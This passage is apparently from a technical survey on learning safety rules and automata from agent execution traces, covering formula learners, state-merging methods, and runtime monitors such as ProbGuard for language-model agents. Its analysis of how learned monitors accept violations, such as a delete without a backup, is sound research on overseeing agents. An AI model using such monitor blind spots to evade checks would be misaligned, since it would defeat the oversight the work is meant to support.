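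A learner can check with little computation whether its sets are enough. Bathie and colleagues prove that a solution exists exactly when, for every positive trace p and every negative trace n, some set contains p but not n.

Suppose first that the condition fails for some pair, so that every set containing p also contains n. Then no combination of these sets by union and intersection can accept p and reject n, however many steps it has. At each step, if p is in a union, it is in at least one of the two parts, and n is in that part too. If p is in an intersection, it is in both parts, and so is n.

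Now suppose the condition holds for every pair. For each positive trace p, take the intersection of all the sets that contain p. This intersection contains p and no negative traces, because for each negative trace n, at least one of the sets excludes n. The union of these intersections over all positive traces is exactly the positive set.

If the only formulas are `r`, `b` and `d`, the backup sample fails the test. P1 starts with a read, so only `r` accepts it, and `r` also accepts N1. With the two pieces above, all six pairs pass.

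The construction in the proof has the same form as Neider and Gavran's formula that just records how the positive traces begin. So passing the test guarantees that some combination fits the sample, but not that the combination is a sensible rule.

### Scarlet: enumerate only some formulas, then combine them

Raha and colleagues introduced Boolean Set Cover to this field with their tool Scarlet. Scarlet saves time by generating only "directed" formulas and their mirror images. Directed formulas describe things that happen in a fixed order. In an example about a robot that empties wastebins, `F(o and F X! c)` means that the robot visits an office and, at some later step, the trash container. `F o and F c` is not directed because it doesn't fix the order. The mirror images use "always" and "or" instead of "eventually" and "and". One of them, `G not w`, means "never enter the wet area".

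Scarlet then combines the formulas greedily. It gives each one a score,

`score = (number of traces classified correctly) / (√size + 1)`

so that a long formula has to classify more traces correctly to compete with a short one. At each round Scarlet takes the five formulas with the highest scores and joins each of them with every other formula, by "and" and by "or". It keeps the combinations that raise the score and repeats this until one separates the sample. In the robot example, `F(o and F X! c)` rejects a run with the wrong order, `G not w` rejects two runs through the wet area, and their conjunction rejects all three.

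After Scarlet finds a formula, it keeps searching for a smaller one, so a user can stop it at any time and take the best formula so far. On the 256 samples, Flie timed out 85 times and Scarlet 13 times, and Scarlet still had a formula to return in those 13 cases. With a small change, Scarlet can also return formulas that misclassify a few traces, which helps when some labels are wrong. However, its formulas are sometimes larger than necessary.

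Scarlet leaves out "until" and "release", which is a more serious limit for safety rules. Without these or past-time operators, no formula expresses the backup rule for traces of every length. Suppose a formula uses only "next", "eventually", "always", "and", "or" and "not", and let n be larger than its size. Let z be a block of n reads, a backup, n more reads and a delete. The first trace consists of n + 1 copies of z, and the second is the same except that the first n reads and the first backup are missing. The first trace obeys the rule and the second breaks it by deleting before any backup, but the formula gives the same result for both.

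The formula nevertheless has the same value on both traces. Its "next" operators reach only the opening reads, which are identical. Its "eventually" and "always" operators depend on the parts of the trace that start at later steps. These parts are the same in both traces except for the number of remaining blocks, which is too large for a formula of this size to count. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) uses an argument of this kind in one of its proofs.

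Scarlet can still separate any particular sample of short traces, because "next" can refer to individual steps. The directed formula `(not d) and X!(not d)` separates the backup traces, but it is the rule "no delete in the first two steps" again, with the added requirement that the run has a second step.

### Bolt: enumerate everything up to size 8, then combine

Bolt, the tool by Bathie and colleagues, does not restrict the logic. It enumerates all LTLf formulas up to size 8 with the bit-vector method. If none of them separates the sample, it switches to Boolean Set Cover. (It would never reach the switch on the backup traces, where enumeration stops at four nodes.)

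After the switch, Bolt combines formulas using only "and" and "or", whose results depend only on whether each formula is true at the first step of a trace. Bolt can then keep just the first bit of each row, which makes many previously distinct formulas duplicates. Over 780 tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average.

Bolt then removes dominated formulas. One formula *dominates* another if it is no larger and correctly classifies every trace that the other classifies correctly. Replacing a dominated formula with the one that dominates it never makes a combination larger or less accurate on the sample. Comparing all pairs would take too long with millions of formulas, so Bolt compares each formula only with a few high-scoring candidates of each size, which leaves some dominated formulas in the set.

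The backup example shows what domination can do to a rule. `X! r`, "the second step is a read", accepts P2 and P3 and classifies every trace except P1 correctly. `G not d` is larger and misclassifies both P1 and P2. So `X! r` dominates `G not d`. In the same way, `r U b` dominates `(not d) U b`. After both replacements, the eight-node rule becomes

`(r U b) or X! r`

which has six nodes and still separates the five traces. But it accepts r r d, a delete without a backup. The replacement is correct by the definition of the problem, and it turned a good rule into a bad one.

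Bolt combines the remaining formulas using beam search. It builds combinations in order of weight, and for each weight it keeps only the 100 that classify the most traces correctly. This keeps the search fast, but it can discard one that does poorly by itself but would have been useful in a later combination.

If the beam search finds nothing up to weight 70, Bolt splits the larger of the two trace sets in half and solves the halves separately. It joins the two answers with "or" if it split the positive traces, and with "and" if it split the negative ones. It can repeat this until only one positive and one negative trace remain, when any formula that tells the two apart is enough. By the existence test, such a formula exists whenever the whole problem has a solution. Bolt is therefore certain to find an answer with enough time, though not necessarily the smallest one. An answer that needed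 many splits is close to the memorising construction in the proof.

### How well does Bolt work?

Bathie and colleagues collected 15,595 learning tasks in ten families and gave each tool 60 seconds per task. The GPU algorithm cannot handle traces of 64 or more steps, so they compared it with Bolt only on the 11,038 tasks with shorter traces.

| Family | Tasks | Scarlet | Bolt | Tasks for GPU comparison | GPU algorithm | Bolt |
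|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | 81 | 74 | 81 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Ordered sequence | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Subword | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 | 1,256 | 1,242 | 1,182 |
| Subset | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 | 1,200 | 1,174 | 710 |
| Hamming | 500 | 3 | 304 | 320 | 308 | 284 |
| Single counter | 46 | 17 | 22 | 31 | 22 | 15 |
| Double counter | 18 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
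| Nim | 63 | 23 | 22 | 42 | 28 | 15 |
| Random conjunctions | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 | 5,448 | 5,442 | 5,366 |
| Random Boolean combinations | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 | 1,235 | 1,226 | 1,188 |
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 | 11,038 | 10,948 | 10,259 |

Bolt solved 92% of the tasks, compared with 74% for Scarlet. It was over 100 times faster than Scarlet on more than 70% of the tasks, and its formula was no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. Bolt solved all the tasks in the ordered-sequence family, which consists of nested "until" formulas. Scarlet, which has no "until", solved 55% of them, and its formulas were on average 1.7 times as large as the smallest known ones.

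Scarlet won clearly in the subset family, whose formulas require several events to occur in any order, such as `F a and F b and F c`. Scarlet's directed pieces fit this form exactly. It also solved one more Nim task than Bolt.

Bolt tied with the GPU algorithm in two families and lost to it in the other eight, most heavily in the subset family. Their average times were almost the same (2.48 seconds for the GPU algorithm and 2.56 for Bolt), although Bolt runs on an ordinary processor without parallelism. Comparing their formula sizes is not very informative because the GPU algorithm uses fewer operators.

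Bathie and colleagues also ran Bolt without the set cover step, using only enumeration. This version either found a smallest formula or ran out of time. The full version solved more tasks, including more of the hard ones, and its formulas were only slightly larger. The results depended heavily on the formula size at which Bolt switches from enumeration to set cover. Raising this limit above 8 led to more time-outs. With a lower limit, Bolt solved about as many tasks, but its formulas were much larger because set cover had only very simple formulas to combine.

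All of these traces are synthetic. The standard method starts from a known formula, turns it into an automaton and samples traces that the automaton accepts or rejects. Some task families use their own scripts instead. A Hamming task, for example, consists of one positive trace and many negative traces made by changing a few of its bits. Traces have 16, 32 or 64 steps, and a task usually has 5, 20 or 100 traces of each kind. In a real agent log, the labels may be wrong, somebody has to choose the propositions, and the rule may not have a short formula.

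The study also measures only speed and formula size. It counts a task as solved when the formula separates the given traces, even if a different formula generated them. The backup example shows that a formula can separate the traces without being the intended rule. Raha and colleagues noticed a related problem in older benchmarks, where a formula much smaller than the original could often separate the randomly drawn traces. Bolt's results are good evidence that set cover makes large searches feasible, but they don't show how often it recovers the intended rule.

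### Why no fast method finds the smallest formula every time

The heuristics in Scarlet and Bolt do not guarantee the smallest formula. Fijalkow and Lagarde proved that, for several small fragments of the logic, a fast method has to give up some guarantee. Their proof is a reduction from ordinary set cover, the NP-complete problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. A fast learner for temporal formulas would also solve set cover quickly.

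A small example shows how the reduction works. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets S1 = {1, 2}, S2 = {2, 3} and S3 = {3}. The only positive trace is a a a a. Each element becomes a negative trace, which has a b at position i if Si contains the element:

- Element 1: b a a a
- Element 2: b b a a
- Element 3: a b b a
- One extra negative trace: a a a b

Suppose the learner may use only "next" and "and". A formula that accepts a a a a can then only require an a at certain positions. Requiring an a at position 1 rejects the traces for elements 1 and 2, the members of S1, and positions 2 and 3 correspond to S2 and S3 in the same way. Because of the extra trace, every solution must reach position 4, so all solutions need the same number of "next" operators and differ only in how many positions they check. One of the smallest solutions is `a and X!(a and X! X! a)`, which checks positions 1,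 2 and 4 and corresponds to choosing S1 and S2. In general, finding the smallest formula means finding the smallest cover.

For formulas built from "next" and "and", a fast algorithm can always find one within three times the smallest size. This is because a formula that has to reach position L has at least L nodes, and one that checks every position up to L has fewer than 3L. No fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size unless P = NP (that is, unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms). Ordinary set cover is harder to approximate. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for it can guarantee a result much better than ln(n) times the optimum, where n is the number of elements. Fijalkow and Lagarde claimed that the same limit holds for formulas with "next" and "and", but the revised version of their paper, by Mascle and colleagues, retracts this claim.

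The logarithmic limit holds for formulas built from "eventually" and "and" if the number of different events can grow with the sample. Here n is the number of negative traces, so adding examples of forbidden behavior can make it harder to guarantee a near-smallest formula.

Mascle and colleagues leave out "until". Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) include it in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* and show that learning is still NP-complete, though for infinite traces. They also show that learning LTL formulas takes only polynomial time if the number of binary operators (such as "and", "or" and "until") has a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore lies mostly in combining smaller formulas, which Scarlet and Bolt do with a heuristic.

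These worst-case results matter less than they may seem to for short safety rules such as the backup rule, which has a single binary operator. Failing to find the smallest formula is also not necessarily a problem, since the eight-node formula was better than the four-node and six-node ones.

### A separating formula need not be a safety property

The learning problem asks only that a formula fit complete, labelled runs. Nothing in it requires that a violation be final. Suppose the learner combines only pieces with one or two nodes. One solution for the backup traces is

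`(r and F b) or X! r`

The formula correctly rejects N1 = r d. But if the agent makes a backup after that delete, the run becomes r d b, which the formula accepts because it starts with a read and contains a backup. A component that blocks actions could not use this formula to stop the delete, because a later backup could still make the run acceptable.

A union can be a safety property even when one of its parts is not. For example, `(not d) U b` is not a safety property, but its union with `G not d` is, because `G not d` accepts exactly the runs in which the agent never deletes and so needs no backup.

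A learner can guarantee that its result is a safety property by using "and" and "or" to combine only formulas that are themselves safety properties. If a trace violates an "and", it violates at least one of the two parts, and a bad prefix for that part is also bad for the whole. If a trace violates an "or", it violates both parts, and the longer of their two bad prefixes rules out both. Boolean Set Cover can therefore stay as it is, provided it is given only safety formulas to combine. Bolt's enumeration works with any set of operators, though Bathie and colleagues did not test this restriction.

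The choice of operators matters because formulas built only from "always", "and", "or" and propositions, negated or not, cannot separate the backup traces, even though they are all safety properties. If such a formula holds on a trace, it still holds after we delete any steps other than the first, because "always" then has fewer steps to check. Deleting the backup from P1 = r b d leaves r d, which is N1, so every such formula that accepts P1 also accepts N1. Mascle and colleagues prove a general version of this fact. These formulas can forbid events, but they cannot make a later event depend on an earlier one having happened.

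Either of two additions fixes this. The first is a proposition B, meaning "the agent has already made a backup". The rule then becomes `G(B or not d)`, and the labelling function has to track whether a backup has happened. The second is the operator "release". When formulas can use "release" and weak next, and can negate only propositions, the smallest formula that separates the five traces is the supervisor's rule, `b R (not d)`, with four nodes. The flawed rule about reads becomes `(not r) R (not d)`, with five. The supervisor's rule is smaller partly by luck. The restriction on negation makes the flawed rule longer because it has to negate `r`, but on another sample the wrong rule could be shorter.

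No safety property can separate a sample in which a negative trace is a prefix of a positive one, because any safety property that accepts the longer trace also accepts the shorter one. For example, a supervisor might label r unacceptable because the agent stopped without making a backup, and label r b acceptable. If there is no such pair, a safety formula can separate the traces using only weak next, by forbidding runs that begin with a negative trace. A learner can check for such pairs before it starts. Any pair it finds means either that a label is wrong or that the supervisor also wants the agent to get something done, which no safety rule can require.

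## How do automaton learners turn traces into a model of behaviour?

An automaton learner produces a finite set of states connected by transitions, each labelled with an event, whereas templates and set cover produce formulas. A run begins in the start state and follows one transition per event. The automaton rejects the run if the current state has no transition for the next event, or if the run ends in a state that is not accepting.

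An automaton for the backup rule needs only two states, both accepting. In "no backup yet", the only allowed actions are reading and making a backup. Making a backup leads to "backup made", where every action is allowed. A learner would have to infer these two states from traces.

### From a prefix tree to an automaton

Most learners that work from a fixed set of traces use state merging. They start with a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix in the traces. The positive traces of the backup example give a tree with eight states (a star marks the end of a trace):

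```
start --r--> r --b--> rb --d--> rbd*
             r --r--> rr*
start --b--> b --r--> br --d--> brd*
```

This tree accepts only P1, P2 and P3. The learner generalises by merging states, and a merged state keeps the transitions of both originals. For example, merging "start" with "r" creates a loop that lets the agent read any number of times.

Merging two states can force other merges. If both states have a transition for the same event, the states those transitions lead to must merge too, or the next state would be ambiguous (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025, *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*). Merging "start" with "r" therefore also brings "rr" into the same merged state and merges "rb" with "b".

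Automaton learners look for a small automaton that fits the traces. Minimising the tree is NP-hard, as *Learning state machines via efficient hashing of future traces* (2022) notes, so learners merge states greedily. Many keep a set of "red" states found to be distinct, which at first contains only the start state. Other states one step away from a red state are "blue". If a blue state is compatible with a red one, the learner merges them. Otherwise, the blue state becomes red. The process ends when no blue states remain.

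### When may two states merge?

RPNI, short for "regular positive and negative inference", uses the negative traces. According to *Review of Automaton Learning Algorithms with Polynomial Complexity* (2024), it keeps a merge only if the resulting automaton still rejects all of them. On the backup sample it proceeds as follows:

1. Merging "b" with "start" would force "br" into "r". A delete could then follow a first read, so the automaton would accept N1 = r d. RPNI rejects the merge, and "b" becomes red.
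2. Merging "r" with "start" lets in neither N1 nor N2, so RPNI keeps it.
3. Merging "br" with "start" would again let in N1, but merging it with "b" works. This also merges the ends of P1 and P2.
4. The merged end state can join "start".

The learned automaton has two states. In the first, the only accepting state, the agent may read or make a backup. A backup leads to the second state, where the agent may read or delete, and a delete leads back to the first. If we ignore the reads, every accepted run consists of backup–delete pairs. This is the overly strict Alternating template that the miner Perracotta found in the same traces.

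In step 4, RPNI could also have merged the end state with the second state. The resulting automaton is much closer to the supervisor's rule, since it lets the agent read, delete or stop at any time after a backup. It still has no transition for a second backup, because none of the traces contain one. So the order of the merges alone can determine which rule RPNI learns, and RPNI does not fully specify this order, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) points out.

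EDSM ("evidence-driven state merging") scores each possible merge and performs the one with the highest score. In von Berg and Aichernig's version, the score is the number of compatibility checks that the merge triggers, because a merge that passes many checks has more evidence behind it. Merging "r" with "start" combines five states into two, so it scores 3. EDSM won the Abbadingo competition for automaton learners, according to *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025). The score doesn't help with step 4, where both options score 1.

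The k-tails algorithm needs no negative traces, but the user has to choose a number k. It merges two states if the same sequences of k events follow both. With k = 1, it merges "start" with "r", because either a read or a backup can follow each of them. It also merges "rb" with "br", which both lead to a delete, and merges the three end states. The resulting automaton rejects both N1 and N2, though the learner was given neither. It also accepts the harmless run b d, so it does not capture the agent's habit of reading before it deletes.

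This success depends on the sample. Suppose the log contains only r r and b r r d. A read follows each of the prefixes r, b and b r, so k-tails with k = 1 merges their three states, and the automaton accepts r r d, a trace that deletes without a backup. With k = 2 the three states stay separate. *Synergizing Specification Miners through Model Fissions and Fusions* explains that a small k can cause incorrect merges, while a large k allows few merges and so generalises little.

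Alergia compares how often events occur. Suppose an event follows one state in f1 of n1 visits and another state in f2 of n2 visits. Alergia keeps the states apart if

`|f1/n1 - f2/n2| > sqrt(ln(2/α) / 2) * (1/sqrt(n1) + 1/sqrt(n2))`

where the user chooses α. It makes the same comparison for the states that come later. Take an agent that never deletes before a backup and deletes in 20% of steps after one. With α = 0.005 and 100 visits to each state, the right-hand side is about 0.35. If no other event distinguishes the two states, Alergia merges them, and the automaton permits deletes without a backup. It needs about 300 visits to each state to keep them apart.

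| Learner | Merges two states if | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| k-tails | the same sequences of k events follow both | positive traces and a value for k |
| RPNI | the automaton still rejects every negative trace | positive and negative traces |
| EDSM | the same holds, with the best-supported merge first | positive and negative traces |
| Alergia | event frequencies do not differ significantly | many positive traces and a value for α |

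The L* algorithm learns by querying an oracle instead of working from a fixed sample. *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces* (2020) describes two kinds of query. For a membership query, the oracle decides whether a particular run, such as b b d, is acceptable. For an equivalence query, it decides whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, supplies a run on which the automaton is wrong. A membership query can't be answered from a log that doesn't contain the run. Running the agent wouldn't help either, since that shows what the agent does, not what it is allowed to do. For a safety rule, the supervisor would have to answer the queries, and checking a whole automaton for errors may be about as hard as writing the rule.

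### Automata from the traces of language-model agents

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler test, merging two states whenever the last event before them was the same. This gives one state per type of event, plus the start state. The method then drops any transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state. All states are accepting. The result is a deterministic version of the "directly-follows graph", a standard tool for analysing business processes.

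Before the automaton is built, each message in a log is turned into a single event, such as the name of the tool that the agent called. The rules for this were written by hand for each dataset, though language models can also convert logs into events.

The twelve datasets cover coding, customer service, and web, desktop and phone use, among other tasks. Each has 184 to 8,337 runs and 6 to 42 event types, so the automata have 7 to 43 states. Building an automaton takes at most 110 milliseconds.

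Cho and colleagues built each automaton from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. Their main measure is replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that the automaton can follow before it reaches a missing transition. Average fitness on the held-out runs was at least 0.997 for every dataset.

An automaton that allows everything has a fitness of 1, so Cho and colleagues also tested what their automata reject. On their datasets, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. Deleting one step from a real run was harder to detect than other single changes, and the automata rejected between 61% and 98% of these runs. This matters for safety rules because violations often skip a required step. For example, N1 = r d is P1 = r b d without the backup.

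The table shows the number of states for four of the datasets, with replay fitness in brackets.

| Dataset | Last-event merging | Alergia | k-tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (web) | 8 (1.000) | 8 (1.000) | 96 (0.905) | 476 (0.970) |
| WebArena (web) | 25 (1.000) | 149 (1.000) | 164 (1.000) | 382 (1.000) |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 (0.999) | 35 (0.999) | 333 (0.971) | 59,510 (0.646) |
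| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 43 (1.000) | 75 (0.999) | timed out | 63,897 (0.491) |

The comparison with RPNI is weak evidence about RPNI itself. Cho and colleagues gave it no negative traces, and it hit their 120-second limit on most datasets. Without negative traces, RPNI as usually defined never rejects a merge, so it should end up with a single state that allows everything, as EDSM did. The huge RPNI automata therefore seem to come from the implementation. Alergia is a fairer comparison because it is designed for positive traces. It matched the fitness of last-event merging with between one and six times as many states.

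Four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini) worked on the same problems in tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A single automaton had a fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs, but it had been built from runs of all four. A stronger test is to build an automaton from one model's runs and test it on another's, which gave an average fitness of 0.962 to 0.990 in the three domains. The available tools and the task seem to determine which steps can follow each other more than the choice of model does, at least for these four models from 2025.

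### Predicting failure

Cho and colleagues also used the automata to predict whether a run would fail its task. They replayed each run and recorded, for every state, how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred. They added measures of how surprising the transitions were, and trained a classifier on all these features.

They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is chance). On held-out runs it ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith, a synthetic coding dataset, to 0.941 on tau2-bench telecom. On ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels, it was 0.894.

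The automaton itself may contribute little to these results. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier scored 0.813 with the per-state features and 0.793 with ordinary statistics of the event sequence, such as its length and the frequency of each event. The per-state features also had the advantage of including message lengths and error rates, which the sequence statistics left out.

A monitor that flags runs cycling among a few states scored slightly worse on SWE-agent than flagging every run would. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score (which combines these two numbers) of 0.904. Because 84.3% of SWE-agent runs fail, flagging every run would score 0.914. The monitor raised its alarm after 32% of a run on average. With a much stricter threshold on cycling, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

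### A violation that the automaton accepts

Last-event merging fails on the backup example. Before filtering, the three positive traces give four states ("start", "r", "b" and "d") and these transitions:

| From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|
| start | r | P1 and P3 |
| start | b | P2 |
| r | b | P1 |
| r | r | P3 |
| r | d | P2 |
| b | d | P1 |
| b | r | P2 |

The automaton rejects N2 = d b because no run starts with a delete. But it accepts N1 = r d, the violation the rule is meant to prevent, because P3 starts with a read and P2 = b r d has a delete right after a read. In P2 the agent had already made a backup, but the state "r" only records that the last event was a read.

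The filter for rare transitions doesn't solve this. If each of the three runs occurs twice in the log, every transition has a count of at least two, so the filter removes nothing.

Recording more recent events in each state doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each state records the last ten events, and the log contains an acceptable run with a backup, ten reads and a delete, in that order. If another run in the log starts with ten reads, both runs reach the same state after their ten reads, so the automaton will also accept ten reads and a delete with no backup. The same problem arises for any fixed number of events.

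The problem is which facts about the past the automaton's states record, not how many states it has, since the correct automaton has only two and this one has four. A compact model can describe an agent's typical behaviour almost perfectly and still miss a rule that depends on a much earlier event. One remedy is to change the events, for example by labelling reads differently before and after the first backup. But whoever writes the labelling function then has to know most of the rule already, namely that backups matter.

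### Estimating the probability of a violation

A monitor can estimate how likely the agent is to break a rule later, instead of checking whether the next step is allowed. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition. The paper's motivating example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

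An expert first chooses the relevant propositions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and defines which combinations are unsafe. Each combination of truth values is a state. ProbGuard then counts transitions in recorded runs and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

`(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)`

Here `n_ij` is the number of observed moves from i to j, `n_i` is the number of observed moves out of i, and `k_i` is the number of states that can follow i. Adding 1 to each count gives possible but unobserved moves a nonzero probability. During a run, ProbGuard computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

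For the backup rule, suppose that before its first backup an agent reads in 70% of steps, makes a backup in 20% and deletes in 10%. Let x be the probability that it eventually deletes without a backup. Then x = 0.7x + 0.1, so x = 1/3 and the probability of staying safe is 2/3. With θ = 0.7, the monitor would intervene at the start of every run, although two out of three would have stayed safe. With θ = 0.5, it would never intervene before a violation. The estimate stays the same while the agent reads because the state doesn't change, so a useful warning would need a model whose states change as the risk develops.

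ProbGuard has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that, with enough data, the estimated probability is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee holds only if the future depends only on the current state, and it does not cover errors from badly chosen propositions. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task, so the guarantee does not apply to the models they tested.

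They tested the household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to a predicted violation | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevents nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. The warning allows about as many completed tasks as stopping at θ = 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs.

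Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system in a simulator. With θ = 0.3, it predicted the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The longest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, but in three scenarios the warning came less than one second before. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning time grew to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

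Cho and colleagues compared ProbGuard with their own method for predicting task failure. Across five datasets, ProbGuard averaged an AUROC of 0.641 and their method 0.817. The datasets had no expert-chosen propositions, so Cho and colleagues used the last event as ProbGuard's state and treated events common in failed runs as unsafe. The comparison therefore shows mainly how much ProbGuard depends on its propositions. It also tests prediction of task failure, while ProbGuard is meant to predict violations of a known safety rule. Some shields, which block unsafe actions, also use learned models to look ahead.

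### Learning from demonstrations

In robotics, the traces are often demonstrations by a human expert. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, learn an automaton in which each state is the set of sub-goals that the robot has completed so far. They find the sub-goals by using clustering to identify situations that recur across demonstrations. In one task, a person builds a tower from a red and a yellow block with a green block on top. The automaton allows either base block to come first but requires the green block to come last.

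These states record the distant past, so the method does better on the backup example. If reading, backing up and deleting are the sub-goals, P1 and P2 both pass through the state {read, backup} before the delete. No trace has a delete from the state {read}, so the automaton rejects N1 = r d. But it also rejects the harmless run b d, because in both P1 and P2 the agent had read the file before deleting it. The method has learned the agent's habit along with the rule, as the template miner Texada did. The method also counts each sub-goal only once, so it cannot express a limit on repeated deletes. With n sub-goals there can be up to 2^n states, though the automaton contains only those that occur in the demonstrations.

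The transition probabilities reflect how often the demonstrators chose each option, so a low probability does not mean that an option is dangerous. Baert and colleagues interpret the probabilities as preferences, and their robot normally picks the most likely next sub-goal. When it could not find the yellow block in a stacking task, it switched to another order that the automaton allowed.

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, also learn probabilistic automata from demonstrations, but they supply the safety rule separately. They adapt EDSM so that the automaton satisfies this rule throughout merging. In their example, an underwater robot learns from demonstrations to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, while the supplied rule requires it to avoid coral reefs. The rule serves the same purpose as negative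 traces, because it prevents merges that would allow unsafe runs. In the backup example, it would prevent the merge that makes the automaton accept r d. This makes the learned task safe, but someone has to know the rule in advance.

### Automata compared with formulas

Automata can express more than LTLf. For example, an automaton can express the rule "ask for confirmation right before every second delete", where extra confirmations are allowed, by tracking whether the number of deletes so far is odd or even. LTLf cannot count in this way, so no LTLf formula can express the rule for runs of every length. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, though it can be very large. Watanabe and colleagues give this as a reason to learn an automaton directly if a planner needs one anyway.

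Formulas are usually easier to review than automata. A person can read "no delete before a backup" and accept or reject it without looking at any other rule. In an automaton with 43 states, the same rule may depend on many states and transitions, and the reviewer has to check that no path reaches a delete before a backup. An automaton is more useful for seeing the whole workflow, for instance to find a loop where an agent gets stuck.

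SpecForge, a tool by Le and colleagues, combines automaton learning with templates. It runs seven automaton miners on the same traces and checks which of six LTL templates, including "a is always preceded by b", hold in each automaton. It then selects some of these constraints, for example those that hold in most of the automata, and builds a new automaton from them. On the backup traces, the k-tails automaton with k = 1 satisfies "a delete is always preceded by a backup" but not "a delete is always preceded by a read", so the checking step would recover the backup rule but not the habit of reading before a delete.

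Le and colleagues tested SpecForge on 13 software library classes. Its average precision was 90.57%, so most of the behaviour its automata accepted was correct. Its average recall was only 54.58%, so the automata rejected almost half of the correct behaviour. That may be acceptable for documentation, but a monitor using such an automaton would block far too much correct behaviour.

The two approaches also need different data. The formula learners in the previous section need negative traces but can work with a handful of runs. Alergia and last-event merging need only positive traces, but many of them. Cho and colleagues calculate that if each of r transitions occurs in a run with probability at least p, then

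`N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p`

independent runs are enough to observe all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 693 runs. But observing every transition does not reveal the rule behind them, and Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough in general to identify the language they come from.

### Usual and permitted behaviour

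An automaton learned from unlabelled runs describes what an agent usually does. If the agent often deletes files without a backup, the automaton will include this as normal behaviour. Cho and colleagues built their main automata from successful and failed runs together, and replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance.

Separating the runs by outcome is of limited help. On tau2-bench, the automata for successful and failed runs had the same states and transitions and differed only in how often the agents used them. On SWE-agent, the automaton for successful runs had 9 states and the one for failed runs had 25, but the 16 extra states came from rare variants of tool output, which a safety specification would have little reason to forbid.

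A missing transition is just as ambiguous, because the action may be forbidden or the agent may never have tried it. On the backup traces, last-event merging produces an automaton that accepts r d, a delete with no backup, and rejects the harmless run b b d because no trace contains two backups in a row. More positive runs would probably add the transition from one backup to another, but they would never remove the transition from a read to a delete, because that sequence is acceptable after a backup.

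## What can be learned when violations are missing or labels are wrong?

Most formula learners need unacceptable traces, which can be hard to get. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that collecting them in medicine or driving could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians.

With only positive traces, the formula `true` always fits, and so does a formula that accepts only the recorded traces. For the backup log, the second formula would block an agent that reads three times, because no recorded trace does.

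Many rules between these extremes also fit. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trace in which p holds at all three steps. The rule could be "p always holds", "p holds at some point" or "p holds for the first three steps". More safe traces can eliminate rules that are too strict, but they can't eliminate a rule that is too permissive, because such a rule accepts every safe trace.

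### Gold's theorem

Gold's theorem of 1967 shows that even unlimited positive data does not solve this problem in general. In Gold's setting, a learner receives acceptable traces one at a time and guesses a rule after each one. The traces can come in any order, but every acceptable trace eventually appears. The learner *identifies* a class of rules *in the limit* if, for every rule in the class and every order of traces, its guesses eventually stop changing and are correct. Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains every finite set of traces and at least one infinite set. Roy and colleagues note that the result applies to finite automata and LTLf formulas.

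Restricting the class to safety properties does not make every rule identifiable from compliant traces alone. Suppose the class contains the rules "only reads, and at most n of them" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, as well as "only reads" with no limit, and a learner can identify each of the limited rules. If we show it the trace r repeatedly, it eventually guesses "at most one read". If we then add r r and repeat both traces, it eventually guesses "at most two reads", and so on. If we continue forever, every sequence of reads appears, so the correct rule is "only reads". But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it cannot identify that rule.

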